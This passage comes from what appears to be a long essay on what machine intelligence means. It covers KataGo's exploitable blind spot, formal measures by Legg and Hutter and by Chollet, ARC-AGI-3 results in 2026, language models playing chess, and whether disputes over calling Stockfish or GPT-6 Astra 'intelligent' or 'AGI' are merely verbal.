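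These results are compatible because the studies tested different programs on different tasks, judging the shape of a natural protein and predicting how a small molecule will bind to an altered one. But a chemist who knew why ATP binds to the enzyme wouldn't expect it to stay in a pocket that had no room for it. The programs that predicted binding seem to have learned where ATP usually goes in proteins of this type, but not enough about why.

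### Do odd failures show a lack of intelligence?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject critics' common argument that a neural network never understood its task if it makes mistakes no human would make. Their main examples are image-labelling programs, which can give a completely wrong label to a picture that researchers have altered too slightly for people to notice. Some critics conclude that such programs only apply statistical rules and do not grasp what they are labelling.

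Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that we should expect a system built differently from a human brain to fail in different places. They cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which suggest that the programs respond consistently to real features that people can't see in the pictures. They also point out that humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that humans lack general intelligence. If intelligence has many dimensions, as they believe, a bizarre mistake on its own shows only that the system has a specific weakness.

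Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't discuss Go, but part of their argument applies to it. Losing to the ring trick doesn't take away KataGo's ability in ordinary games, so anyone who considered it intelligent because of that ability still can. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman insight with surprising errors even within a single domain, as KataGo does.

The defence based on hidden features doesn't apply to KataGo, though. When a program mislabels an altered picture, it may be responding to a real pattern that people don't care about. In Go, the rules alone decide whether a group is captured, and KataGo was wrong about its ring under those rules. The same failure appeared in several programs and persisted despite attempts to train it away. It is good evidence that KataGo lacks the ordinary human concept of a safe group, even if it has some other kind of intelligence.

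The comparison with optical illusions is also weaker than it looks. People who know about an illusion still see it, but they can correct for it by measuring. Pelrine could keep beating KataGo with the same trick because its network didn't change between games. A human opponent would have started to watch for the trick after losing to it a few times.

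## Intelligence as breadth or as speed of learning

KataGo's narrowness counts against it if intelligence is breadth, but its failure to adapt to the ring trick matters more if intelligence is speed of learning. Researchers have proposed exact definitions based on each idea.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turned their definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

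Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions, and Υ(π) is its intelligence.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which responds to each action with something to observe and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone keeps tossing two coins, and the agent earns a dollar each time it guesses the number of heads.
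- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, and each extra bit of complexity halves it. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula produces the same four numbers and then 58.

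Speed earns some credit too, because an agent that takes a long time to understand an environment usually misses rewards in the meantime.

The table below compares a chess specialist with a modest generalist in four environments. The complexities and rewards are invented.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep choosing the action that pays | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.8 |
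| Alternate between two actions | 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Give up a small reward now for a bigger one later | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Play chess | 10 bits | 0.001 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.001 | 0.15 |

The generalist can't play chess and isn't outstanding at anything else, but its score is about 150 times the specialist's. For the same reason, *Universal Intelligence* ranks Deep Blue below a very basic learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action and picks the action with the best record nine times out of ten. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

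### How the reference machine can reverse the order

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so anyone using the formula must choose a "reference machine", an idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching machines changes an environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, because a translator program can convert programs written for one machine to run on the other. That change hardly matters when comparing files of a billion bits, but in Legg and Hutter's formula a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight about a thousandfold.

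Suppose a different machine has the rules of chess built in, so that chess takes only 1 bit, while the other three environments take 4 bits more than before. Chess now has a weight of 0.5, and the specialist scores 0.5. The generalist's total falls by a factor of 16, to about 0.009. The specialist is now far ahead, although neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this can happen to any agent. They started with AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the formula. (Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out its calculations.) They described an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward ever again, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. They then chose a reference machine that gives this environment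 nearly all the weight. If the environment gets 99.9 percent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

Leike and Hutter also proved that for any computable way of behaving, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. That includes doing nothing, and it would also include playing chess like Stockfish. They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

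A defender can point out that Leike and Hutter themselves call these machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that programs translate easily to and from some ordinary machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the ordinary machine. Still, a machine that favours Stockfish needs something like chess built into it, which is unlikely to happen by accident. A chess engine's low ranking is therefore fairly safe, but the ranking of two broadly capable systems with different strengths could change with the choice of machine.

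The weights cause another problem even on a natural machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. Doing well in the more complex environments therefore adds almost nothing to the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

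Nobody can calculate the exact score of a real system either, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to develop a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Legg and Hutter were also unsure how well a person would do. They suggested that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing what human senses provide.

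### Chollet's definition and AlphaZero

Chollet's definition of intelligence takes account of a system's experience, its built-in knowledge (which he calls priors), and generalization difficulty, which is roughly how much the tasks differ from what the system has already practised. A system gets more credit for gaining skill at less familiar tasks.

AlphaZero gained great skill at chess, but it had the rules and a search method built in, and it trained on 44 million games, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime. The generalization difficulty was modest, because its opponents played the same game it had practised. The network also gains no new skill once training ends. The training algorithm rates higher under Chollet's definition, because it learned three games.

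The comparison with a human player is rough, because people also learn from books and coaches and start with a brain shaped by evolution. Nobody knows how to measure those priors in the same units as AlphaZero's. The two learners also reach different levels of skill, since no one becomes as good as AlphaZero even after a lifetime of games. A fair test would compare how many games each needs to reach the same level.

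Speed of learning may not be all that people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts it as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child, who learns quickly but can do much less, is as intelligent as an adult. A test that demands good results at once mostly measures experience, but if the test allows unlimited time, a system can pass by trying every possible answer. Legg and Hutter settle on learning as quickly as the problem allows, which is close to Chollet's view.

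### ARC-AGI-3 from launch to late 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, designed its third test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), to measure how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar. The test consists of 135 small video games, most of them secret. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and they rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

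The score for each level is

(number of actions a human needed ÷ number of actions the system needed)²

with a cap slightly above 1. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. The human figure is roughly the median among people who completed the level on their first attempt at the game.

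The foundation states that humans can solve all the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it, so a typical person may not be able to solve every one.

At the launch in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1 percent. The table shows what happened next.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
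| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | above 30.2%, in OpenAI's own test |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July scores come from two articles in The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and a later one on OpenAI's response. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both September scores. Faisal (2026) reports the November score of 100 percent in *ARC Prize 2026*. Mowshowitz quotes the standard score for November and also reports 79 percent on the standard setup for Claude Fable 5.2.

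In the standard setup, a model can carry only its written notes from one move to the next. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the same conditions.

The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing the model with people, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and the setup contains no guidance on how to play. By contrast, *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one program written for particular games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game and left it at 0 on another.

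In the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Once the best models understood how a game worked, they usually played about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more trial and error than people, even when they eventually solved a game.

By this measure Astra learns new games faster than a typical person who can complete them. No chess engine has done anything similar. But the score reflects only what happens during the game. Chollet's definition also accounts for what a system starts with, and Astra started with a vast amount of training. Testing Astra also cost far more than testing people. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost nearly $19,000, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a bonus for each one they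 completed.

Some of the progress may come from practice on similar puzzles. The foundation found signs of this with its earlier tests, when a Gemini model correctly used the tests' numerical colour code although it wasn't in the prompt. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. When one of the Witness games combined rules in an unusual way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. This evidence about Opus 5 doesn't show that Astra had the same advantage.

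Specialised systems can also do well on a test of generality. Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 percent, according to Faisal. Teams can prepare for the contest, so its scores are weaker evidence of general ability than the same scores from a model not prepared for the test.

### LeCun, Hassabis and whether people are general

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that even human intelligence is specialised. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, argues that evolution made people good at tasks that mattered for survival, such as walking and recognising objects. Those tasks turned out to be much harder for computers than chess, which people find difficult. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that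 people consider themselves general because they define generality by what people can do.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would do well in every computable environment. Hassabis claimed only that the human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data, as an idealised computer could. He also pointed out that humans invented chess.

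Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people have neither kind of intelligence. People have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They don't notice the rest because they can't see their own blind spots.

This is a good answer to the comparison with an idealised computer, because the relevant measure is how much a system can learn with the resources it actually has. An old laptop could also compute anything computable if it had unlimited time and memory, but nobody would call it a general intelligence for that reason.

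The argument about Carlsen is weaker. It shows that people aren't the best possible chess players, but generality is about how many things a system can do, and a general system may be mediocre at most of them. Chess is a good example of human breadth. Evolution didn't prepare anyone for it, but people invented the game, learned to play it and then built machines that play it better, whereas Stockfish can only play it.

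Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as the field's goal with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which means AI that can learn to exceed humans at any important task humans do and can also do useful things that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it adapts to new tasks, which brings them close to Chollet. They don't deny that people can learn a remarkable range of skills, but they object to his calling human intelligence "general" even in a limited sense.

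### What the no-free-lunch theorem shows

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns methods that search for the best option by trying one after another. Averaged over all possible problems, all such methods do equally well, provided they never try the same option twice.

A simpler case shows why. Suppose a program is given two digits, each 0 or 1, and has to predict a third. There are eight possible sequences. Whatever rule the program follows, it will be right about exactly four of them, because either digit can follow each opening pair. A program that predicts that patterns will continue therefore does no better across the eight sequences than one that predicts they will break.

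The theorem shows that a learner needs some assumption about the problems it will face, but not that all learners do equally well in the real world, where some patterns are much more common than others. A program that predicts the sun will rise tomorrow will do better than one that doesn't. Legg and Hutter's formula also gives simple environments more weight, so the theorem, which weights all problems equally, doesn't apply to it, and some agents score higher than others.

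Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist will beat it. This would rule out a system that is excellent at everything, but Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't require one, since it allows intelligence to come in degrees. The argument also depends on tasks competing for resources, but learning one task can help with another, as learning algebra helps a student with physics. How much a general system loses by being general therefore depends on how much its tasks have in common, which a theorem about all possible problems can't determine.

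### One scale or many

Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. But they deny that anyone can reduce it to a single number without arbitrary choices. On their view, there may be no correct answer to how intelligent a system is overall.

Suppose one system is excellent at mathematics and poor at planning, and another is the reverse. Their ranking depends on how much weight each ability gets. Leike and Hutter's result supports this objection, because the reference machine determines the weights and there is no agreed way to choose it. A ranking is independent of the weights only when one system does at least as well as the other at everything. Stockfish is better than a person at chess, so even that comparison depends on the weights, although a scale would have to give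 chess an unusually large weight to rank Stockfish higher.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, takes the other side. It describes machine intelligence as a continuum that ends in "Universal AI", the theoretical ideal behind AIXI.

The best argument for a single scale comes from psychology. People who do well on tests of reasoning also tend to do well on tests of language and spatial thinking. Charles Spearman called the common factor behind these correlations *g*, for general intelligence. If abilities are correlated, one number can predict many of them, even if it leaves out a good deal. *Universal Intelligence* explains that *g* is compatible with the existence of many abilities. Many psychologists put *g* at the top of a hierarchy with more specialised abilities below it, so someone can have a high *g* and also be unusually musical.

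Language models' scores also tend to rise together. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, their benchmark results improved for years simply because developers used more training data and computing power. Large models therefore do better than small ones on most tests, so a set that includes both will show something like a common factor. But larger models made little progress on the first ARC-AGI test until developers taught them to reason step by step before answering.

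As with McCarthy's example of digit span, a common factor such as *g* is evidence only about systems similar to those in which researchers found it. It therefore gives no reason to expect wider abilities from a chess engine, but it gives some reason to expect them from a new language model, which resembles earlier ones.

### General systems at specialised tasks

If a general system could match the specialists at their tasks, the choice between breadth and skill would matter less. Board games allow a direct comparison. In August 2025 Google and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena, where language models play games against one another. OpenAI's o3 won the first chess tournament, beating xAI's Grok 4 by four games to nil in the final. The standard of play was low, and some models lost games because they couldn't produce a legal move.

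Newer models are much better. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) tested several against chess engines and estimated what their ratings would be on the chess website Lichess. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071, while the median grandmaster there is rated 2730 in fast games. By the Elo formula, that grandmaster could expect to score about 95 points in 100 games against Gemini. The ratings are approximate because each model played only 32 games. The paper did not test GPT-6.

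The same researchers, at Princeton, built a language model called Queen that plays much better and explains its moves. Queen reached a rating of 2697, although it is about a thousandth the size of the leading models. Its advantage comes from Leela, a narrow chess system. Bhaskar and colleagues added connections to a small general-purpose language model so it could read the internal numbers of Leela's network. They trained these connections with questions about the board, such as which pieces could give check, and then gave the model sample explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

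Seven further rounds of training raised Queen's rating from 1782 to 2697. In each round, Queen explained the positions that would follow from its top three moves, another language model combined these into one explanation of the original position, and Queen learned to produce that explanation directly. This resembles AlphaZero's training, in which the network learned to imitate the results of its own search, except that Queen was trained on explanations in words and Stockfish helped to filter out mistakes.

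To find out how much the chess network contributed, Bhaskar and colleagues removed it from the early version and gave the language model a written list of the pieces instead. The rating fell from 1782 to 514, the same rating they gave a model that lost all 32 of its games. On tactical puzzles, the share of first moves that weren't mistakes fell from 73.9 to 9.7 percent. But the network wasn't enough by itself. When the researchers kept it but skipped the questions about the board, the rating was also 514.

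Queen doesn't simply repeat Leela's choices, since it chose a different move in 54 percent of positions with at least five good moves. But its explanations are less reliable than its play, so it can find a strong move and give a poor reason for it. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave Queen's explanations 2.76 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly and gave its own 3.61.

General systems have also begun to design proteins, which until recently was a job for specialised models. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports that laboratory tests of proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs found evidence of binding to all five target molecules. About 11 percent of the designs bound, according to UA.News, which cites a report in Nature. GPT-6.2 worked out the designs by reasoning and writing code, but specialised models helped supply the amino-acid sequences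 and choose which candidates to test.

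## Whether the dispute is only about words

People can agree on how Stockfish chooses its moves, how strong it is and how little else it can do, and still disagree about whether it is intelligent. They may therefore be disagreeing only about what the word "intelligent" means. The best-known expression of this view is Edsger Dijkstra's remark that whether machines can think is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim.

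### Dijkstra's submarine

The remark comes from *The threats to computing science*, a keynote address that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave at a conference in Austin, Texas, in 1984. Dijkstra said that early computing scientists had been unsure what their subject was, and that its founders had made the confusion worse. He said John von Neumann had drawn wild analogies between computers and brains, and Alan Turing had looked for a way to settle whether machines can think, a question Dijkstra considered "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim".

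Dijkstra didn't defend the comparison, because his lecture was about what he thought was the main challenge for computing scientists, keeping programs simple enough to understand, and how society kept pressing them to work on other things. A programmer can write good software without deciding whether it thinks, just as an engineer can build a submarine without deciding whether it swims. Someone could accept this and still believe that whether software thinks matters to philosophers or the public.

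Dijkstra thought that the wrong words could do harm. In the same lecture he accused the computer industry of misleading the public, and mentioned a company advertising "Thought Processors". In *Computing Science* he described talking about inanimate objects as if they were people as a sign of professional immaturity. In another lecture, *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, he warned that people plan for the future in "yesterday's vocabulary", whose words don't quite fit. He returned to submarines in a later piece, which Henk-Jan van Tuyl (2012) translated into English as *How unimportant it is whether submarines can swim*.

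### Turing's replacement question

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing pointed out that if "machine" and "think" just mean what people usually mean by them, an opinion poll could settle whether machines think, which he found absurd. He proposed a different question, based on a party game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the judge. Turing asked whether the judge would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

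Turing called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. Searle was still disputing such claims in 1999, and the argument continued after GPT-4.5 passed Turing's test in 2025. Turing had half expected this, since he admitted that he couldn't drop the original question altogether while people disagreed about whether his own question was a fair replacement.

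Turing's game is also little help with narrow systems. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. Stockfish could handle only the chess problem, so it would certainly fail. But Turing accepted that a machine might lose the game and still be doing something that deserves the name "thinking", though very different from what a person does. This didn't trouble him, because he expected some machine to win. It is a serious gap for anyone asking about Stockfish, because failing the test doesn't settle whether it thinks.

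### Chomsky on flying and swimming

According to a reader quoted in the blog post *Chomsky's misreading of Turing* (2013), the linguist Noam Chomsky takes Turing to mean that whether machines think is a matter of decision, like whether airplanes fly. English speakers say that planes fly, even though planes don't flap their wings, but they don't say that submarines swim. Russian speakers use one verb, *plavat'*, for both swimmers and ships, but the choice of verb doesn't change how a submarine moves.

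The post objects that Turing cared a great deal about thinking machines, and his paper supports this. In it, he answered a series of arguments that such machines were impossible. He also expected "general educated opinion" to change along with the use of words, and people can start using a word differently without changing their opinions.

Chomsky doesn't think everything in this area is about words, though. In an interview with C. J. Polychroniou (2023), *Noam Chomsky Speaks on What ChatGPT Is Really Good For*, he dismissed the computer's victory at chess as "pretty much PR for IBM" and said calculators had long outperformed people. He wants to know how minds work, and a machine that gets the same results by other means may reveal nothing about that. He imagines someone telling scientists who study how insects navigate that airline pilots have already solved the problem. The scientists would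 laugh, because a pilot's success doesn't explain how insects do it. Two people could stop using the word "think" and still disagree about whether chess programs teach us anything about chess players.

### The argument in steps

People who use the submarine comparison to dismiss the whole debate seem to have an argument like this in mind:

1. Those who disagree about whether Stockfish is intelligent agree about what it does.
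2. So they disagree only about whether the word "intelligent" applies to it.
3. If people disagree only about a word, nothing of substance is at issue.
4. So nothing of substance is at issue between them.

The second step doesn't follow from the first. People can agree about everything a program has done and still disagree about how it did it, or about what it would do in a situation nobody has tried. Such disagreement is unlikely with submarines, because engineers know how a propeller works, and someone who says that submarines swim doesn't expect them to do other things that swimming animals do. But people who call a program intelligent often expect it to have other abilities too.

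*All aboard the Turing Submarine*, an essay on the website Nintil, raises a different objection. If "thinking" includes consciousness or understanding, then a machine has it, lacks it or has some of it, whatever anyone calls it. That is correct, but it shows that the dispute is about more than words only when the two sides disagree about whether the machine is conscious or understands anything. If both are sure that Stockfish is not conscious, they may disagree only about whether intelligence requires consciousness, which could be a dispute about a word.

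### Chalmers's method

The philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to tell whether a dispute is only about words in *Verbal Disputes*, which starts with a story from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then at its side, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. Once people distinguish these meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

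Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. It is partly verbal if they also disagree about something else. A dispute over the same sentence can therefore be verbal between one pair of people and substantive between another.

To test whether a dispute is verbal, he suggests banning the suspect word and looking for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about. The new disagreement has to be part of the old one. Roughly, this means that reasonable parties would accept the original sentence if they agreed that the new one was true, and reject it if they agreed that the new one was false. If they can find no such sentence, the dispute was probably verbal.

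Two people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may find, once they stop using the word "planet", that they agree about Pluto's size, its orbit and everything else. But people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife.

### Two people and a chess engine

Suppose Ruth calls Stockfish intelligent and Owen says it isn't. They ban the word, along with near-synonyms such as "smart" and "clever". Ruth explains that she meant the ability to reach a goal, even if only in chess. Owen meant the ability to learn unfamiliar things quickly. Chalmers would have them replace the banned word with two terms, intelligent₁ for Ruth's sense and intelligent₂ for Owen's. They agree that Stockfish is intelligent₁ but not intelligent₂. If they disagree about nothing else, their dispute was only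 about words, like the one about the squirrel.

Another pair might have more left to argue about. The table lists some disagreements that could survive the ban.

| Question | How to investigate it | Answer for Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Will its skill transfer to other tasks? | Try it on them | No, apart from Fischer Random Chess |
| Will it fail where a person wouldn't? | Search for weaknesses, as researchers did with KataGo | Hard to rule out, because no search covers every position |
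| Does it play the way people do? | Compare its calculations with experiments on players | Only in part, since both look ahead but Stockfish examines vastly more positions |
| Does it understand chess? | Study what it represents and how it uses this | Disputed, partly because people disagree about what understanding is |
| Does it matter morally what happens to it? | Ask whether it can feel anything, and whether anything else could give it moral importance | Almost certainly not, on most views |

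Some of these questions are important but aren't part of Ruth and Owen's dispute. Ruth knows that Stockfish can't learn Go and calls it intelligent anyway, so she and Owen don't disagree about transfer. They would if she had assumed that a program so good at chess must be able to learn other games, and if she would stop calling it intelligent once she found out that it can't.

The word "understand" may also need to be banned. Experiments can answer some of the questions people use the word to ask, such as whether a program represents threats, but they can't settle the disagreement between Searle and Dennett. That disagreement is about what it takes for a system to have a mind, not just about a word.

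Chalmers allows an exception, because some concepts may be so basic that people can't state a real disagreement about them without using the word itself. He gives the example of a language whose only moral word is "good". Its speakers couldn't express a moral disagreement without that word, but they could still have one. "Conscious" may be similar, since people who try to explain it usually fall back on "aware" or "feels". So if Ruth and Owen can't restate their disagreement about whether Stockfish is conscious in other words, they may still disagree about more than language.

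### What people expect from the word

People can't always move on from a dispute that a philosopher has shown to be merely verbal, even though, as Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, the right response seems to be to declare it over. In one of Chalmers's cases, a court may have to decide whether an act counts as murder, and the defendant's future depends on the answer. In another, the public comes to regard some treatment of prisoners as "torture", and its attitude may change although nobody has learned anything new about what happened.

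The word "intelligent" has effects of this kind too. If a salesman calls an X-ray-reading program intelligent, a hospital manager deciding which program to buy may assume that it will notice when an image is upside down or belongs to the wrong patient, as a radiologist probably would. If he says only that it matches radiologists on chest X-rays of adults, she is more likely to ask how well it reads children's X-rays. The word also affects who gets the credit. IBM had good reason to like headlines about a machine that outthought Kasparov, whereas Chollet would credit the machine's makers.

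A clear definition might not prevent these misunderstandings, though a defender of the submarine comparison can answer that it would. *Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control*, a chapter on Chalmers's method, objects that he assumes people control what their words mean. Ruth can stipulate that "intelligent" means only "good at reaching a goal", but people who hear her call Stockfish intelligent will still understand the word in their usual way. Leaving the word out is often safer than redefining it, and some writers on AI risk speak of "capabilities" for this reason.

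These effects raise the practical question of how people ought to use the word "intelligent", but they don't make "Is Stockfish intelligent?" a factual question. The salesman's choice of words changes what the manager expects from the program, but it doesn't change what the program can do.

### Better and worse definitions

Chalmers quotes the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, who insists that a whale is a fish while admitting that it has lungs and warm blood. The narrator and the biologist Linnaeus could agree on every fact about whales. But zoologists had a reason to prefer the narrower meaning of "fish", which excludes whales. The animals it covers have far more in common, so a zoologist who knows that something is a fish can infer more about it.

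The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used this example in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) to explain what he called explication, replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. An explication isn't true or false. Carnap judged it by how close it stays to the old concept, how exact it is, how many general laws people can state with it and, least importantly, how simple it is. He was more inclined than Chalmers to see philosophical disputes as verbal. Chalmers writes in *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress* that Carnap tried to dissolve even the mind-body problem in this way. But Carnap still thought some definitions were better than others.

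By Carnap's standards, defining intelligence as skill at a particular task is simple and exact, since anyone can measure skill at chess by counting wins. But this definition supports few conclusions about anything else, and it is far from what most people mean by intelligence. Legg and Hutter's formula is much closer to the everyday idea of broad ability, but it is exact only once someone has chosen a reference machine. Chollet's definition should be the most useful for predicting how a system will cope with an unfamiliar task, if researchers can find a way to apply it. Someone who only wants a strong chess opponent doesn't need that prediction and can judge an engine by its results.

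Which definition is best therefore depends on what it is for. The philosopher Miranda Vilchis separates disputes about terms, concepts and the things themselves. Ruth and Owen can agree about Stockfish, and agree to use different terms for their two ideas, but still have a dispute about concepts if each thinks their own better predicts what machines will do. Evidence is relevant to that dispute because a concept can turn out to predict badly.

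In a 1956 paper, the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are "essentially contested". People use such a concept to praise something complicated, and they reasonably disagree about which parts of it matter most. One person thinks a country is democratic mainly because the majority rules, and another because citizens have equal rights. Gallie thought these arguments could go on forever and still be worth having, because each side has to keep improving its case.

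Intelligence fits much of this description. The word is usually a compliment, and people weigh skill, breadth, quick learning and understanding differently. Gallie also required that the rival uses derive from a model whose authority everyone accepts. The human mind might be that model, although people who argue about machines disagree about which of its features a machine would need to share.

Using a separate numbered term for each concept called "intelligence" would remove some of the confusion, but not all of it. One objection in the chapter on Chalmers's method is that he has no theory of topics, which would explain when people who change their words are still discussing the same subject. Ruth and Owen can agree on whether Stockfish is intelligent₁ and whether it is intelligent₂, and still disagree about which of these abilities deserves the admiration that people give to intelligence.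 That disagreement is about what to value, so further facts about Stockfish may not resolve it.

### When the comparison works

A practical test is whether the two sides would make different predictions. Two people who know Stockfish well would probably agree on how it will do against a grandmaster, at Go or in a conversation. If they also agree that it feels nothing and doesn't matter morally, the submarine comparison is fair. They agree about the engine, though they may still have reasons to prefer different uses of "intelligent".

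The comparison fits a general system such as GPT-6 Astra much less well. Someone who calls Astra intelligent may expect it to do a job unlike anything in its training, while someone who refuses to call it that may expect it to fail as soon as familiar rules appear in an unusual combination. They could still disagree about this without using the word "intelligent", and they could test their predictions.

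## What "AGI" means and which systems qualify

People who think GPT-6 Astra has a kind of intelligence that Stockfish lacks often say Astra is, or nearly is, artificial general intelligence (AGI). No common definition of AGI includes a chess engine, but Astra meets some definitions and not others. Until April 2026, one of these definitions determined who owned what in a partnership worth billions of dollars.

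### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival the human brain, reason with general knowledge and could do almost any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. The phrase didn't catch on until Shane Legg suggested it to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel around 2002. One Useful Thing's *On Jagged AGI* credits Legg, Goertzel and Peter Voss with coining it.

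The people who chose the name "AGI" wanted to set their goal apart from programs like Deep Blue, which did one thing. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Goertzel recalling that, before then, people thought anyone who talked about building thinking machines was "a nutcase".

"General" therefore meant the opposite of "narrow", and a system can be general without being very good. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with the first capable language models. In his view, predicting text takes so much knowledge of the world that people can give such a model almost any task, even if it does many of them badly. He thinks many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence.

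### Paid work

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement. Two definitions can both use "human-level" and still measure different things.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Stockfish doesn't meet this definition because hardly anyone earns a living by choosing chess moves. AlphaFold doesn't meet it either. It can save a laboratory months of expensive measurement, but predicting protein structures is a tiny share of the work people do.

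Because the definition uses the plural "systems", thousands of narrow programs, each better than people at one job, might together meet it by outperforming humans at most work, although none of them would be general. Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody could assess a system against this definition without testing it on an ever-growing list of tasks.

### Breadth and level

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI scale rates systems by how many kinds of task they can do and how well they do them. Stockfish and AlphaFold are at the top level for narrow systems. Getting better at chess or at predicting protein structures can't make them AGI, because it wouldn't increase the range of tasks they can do.

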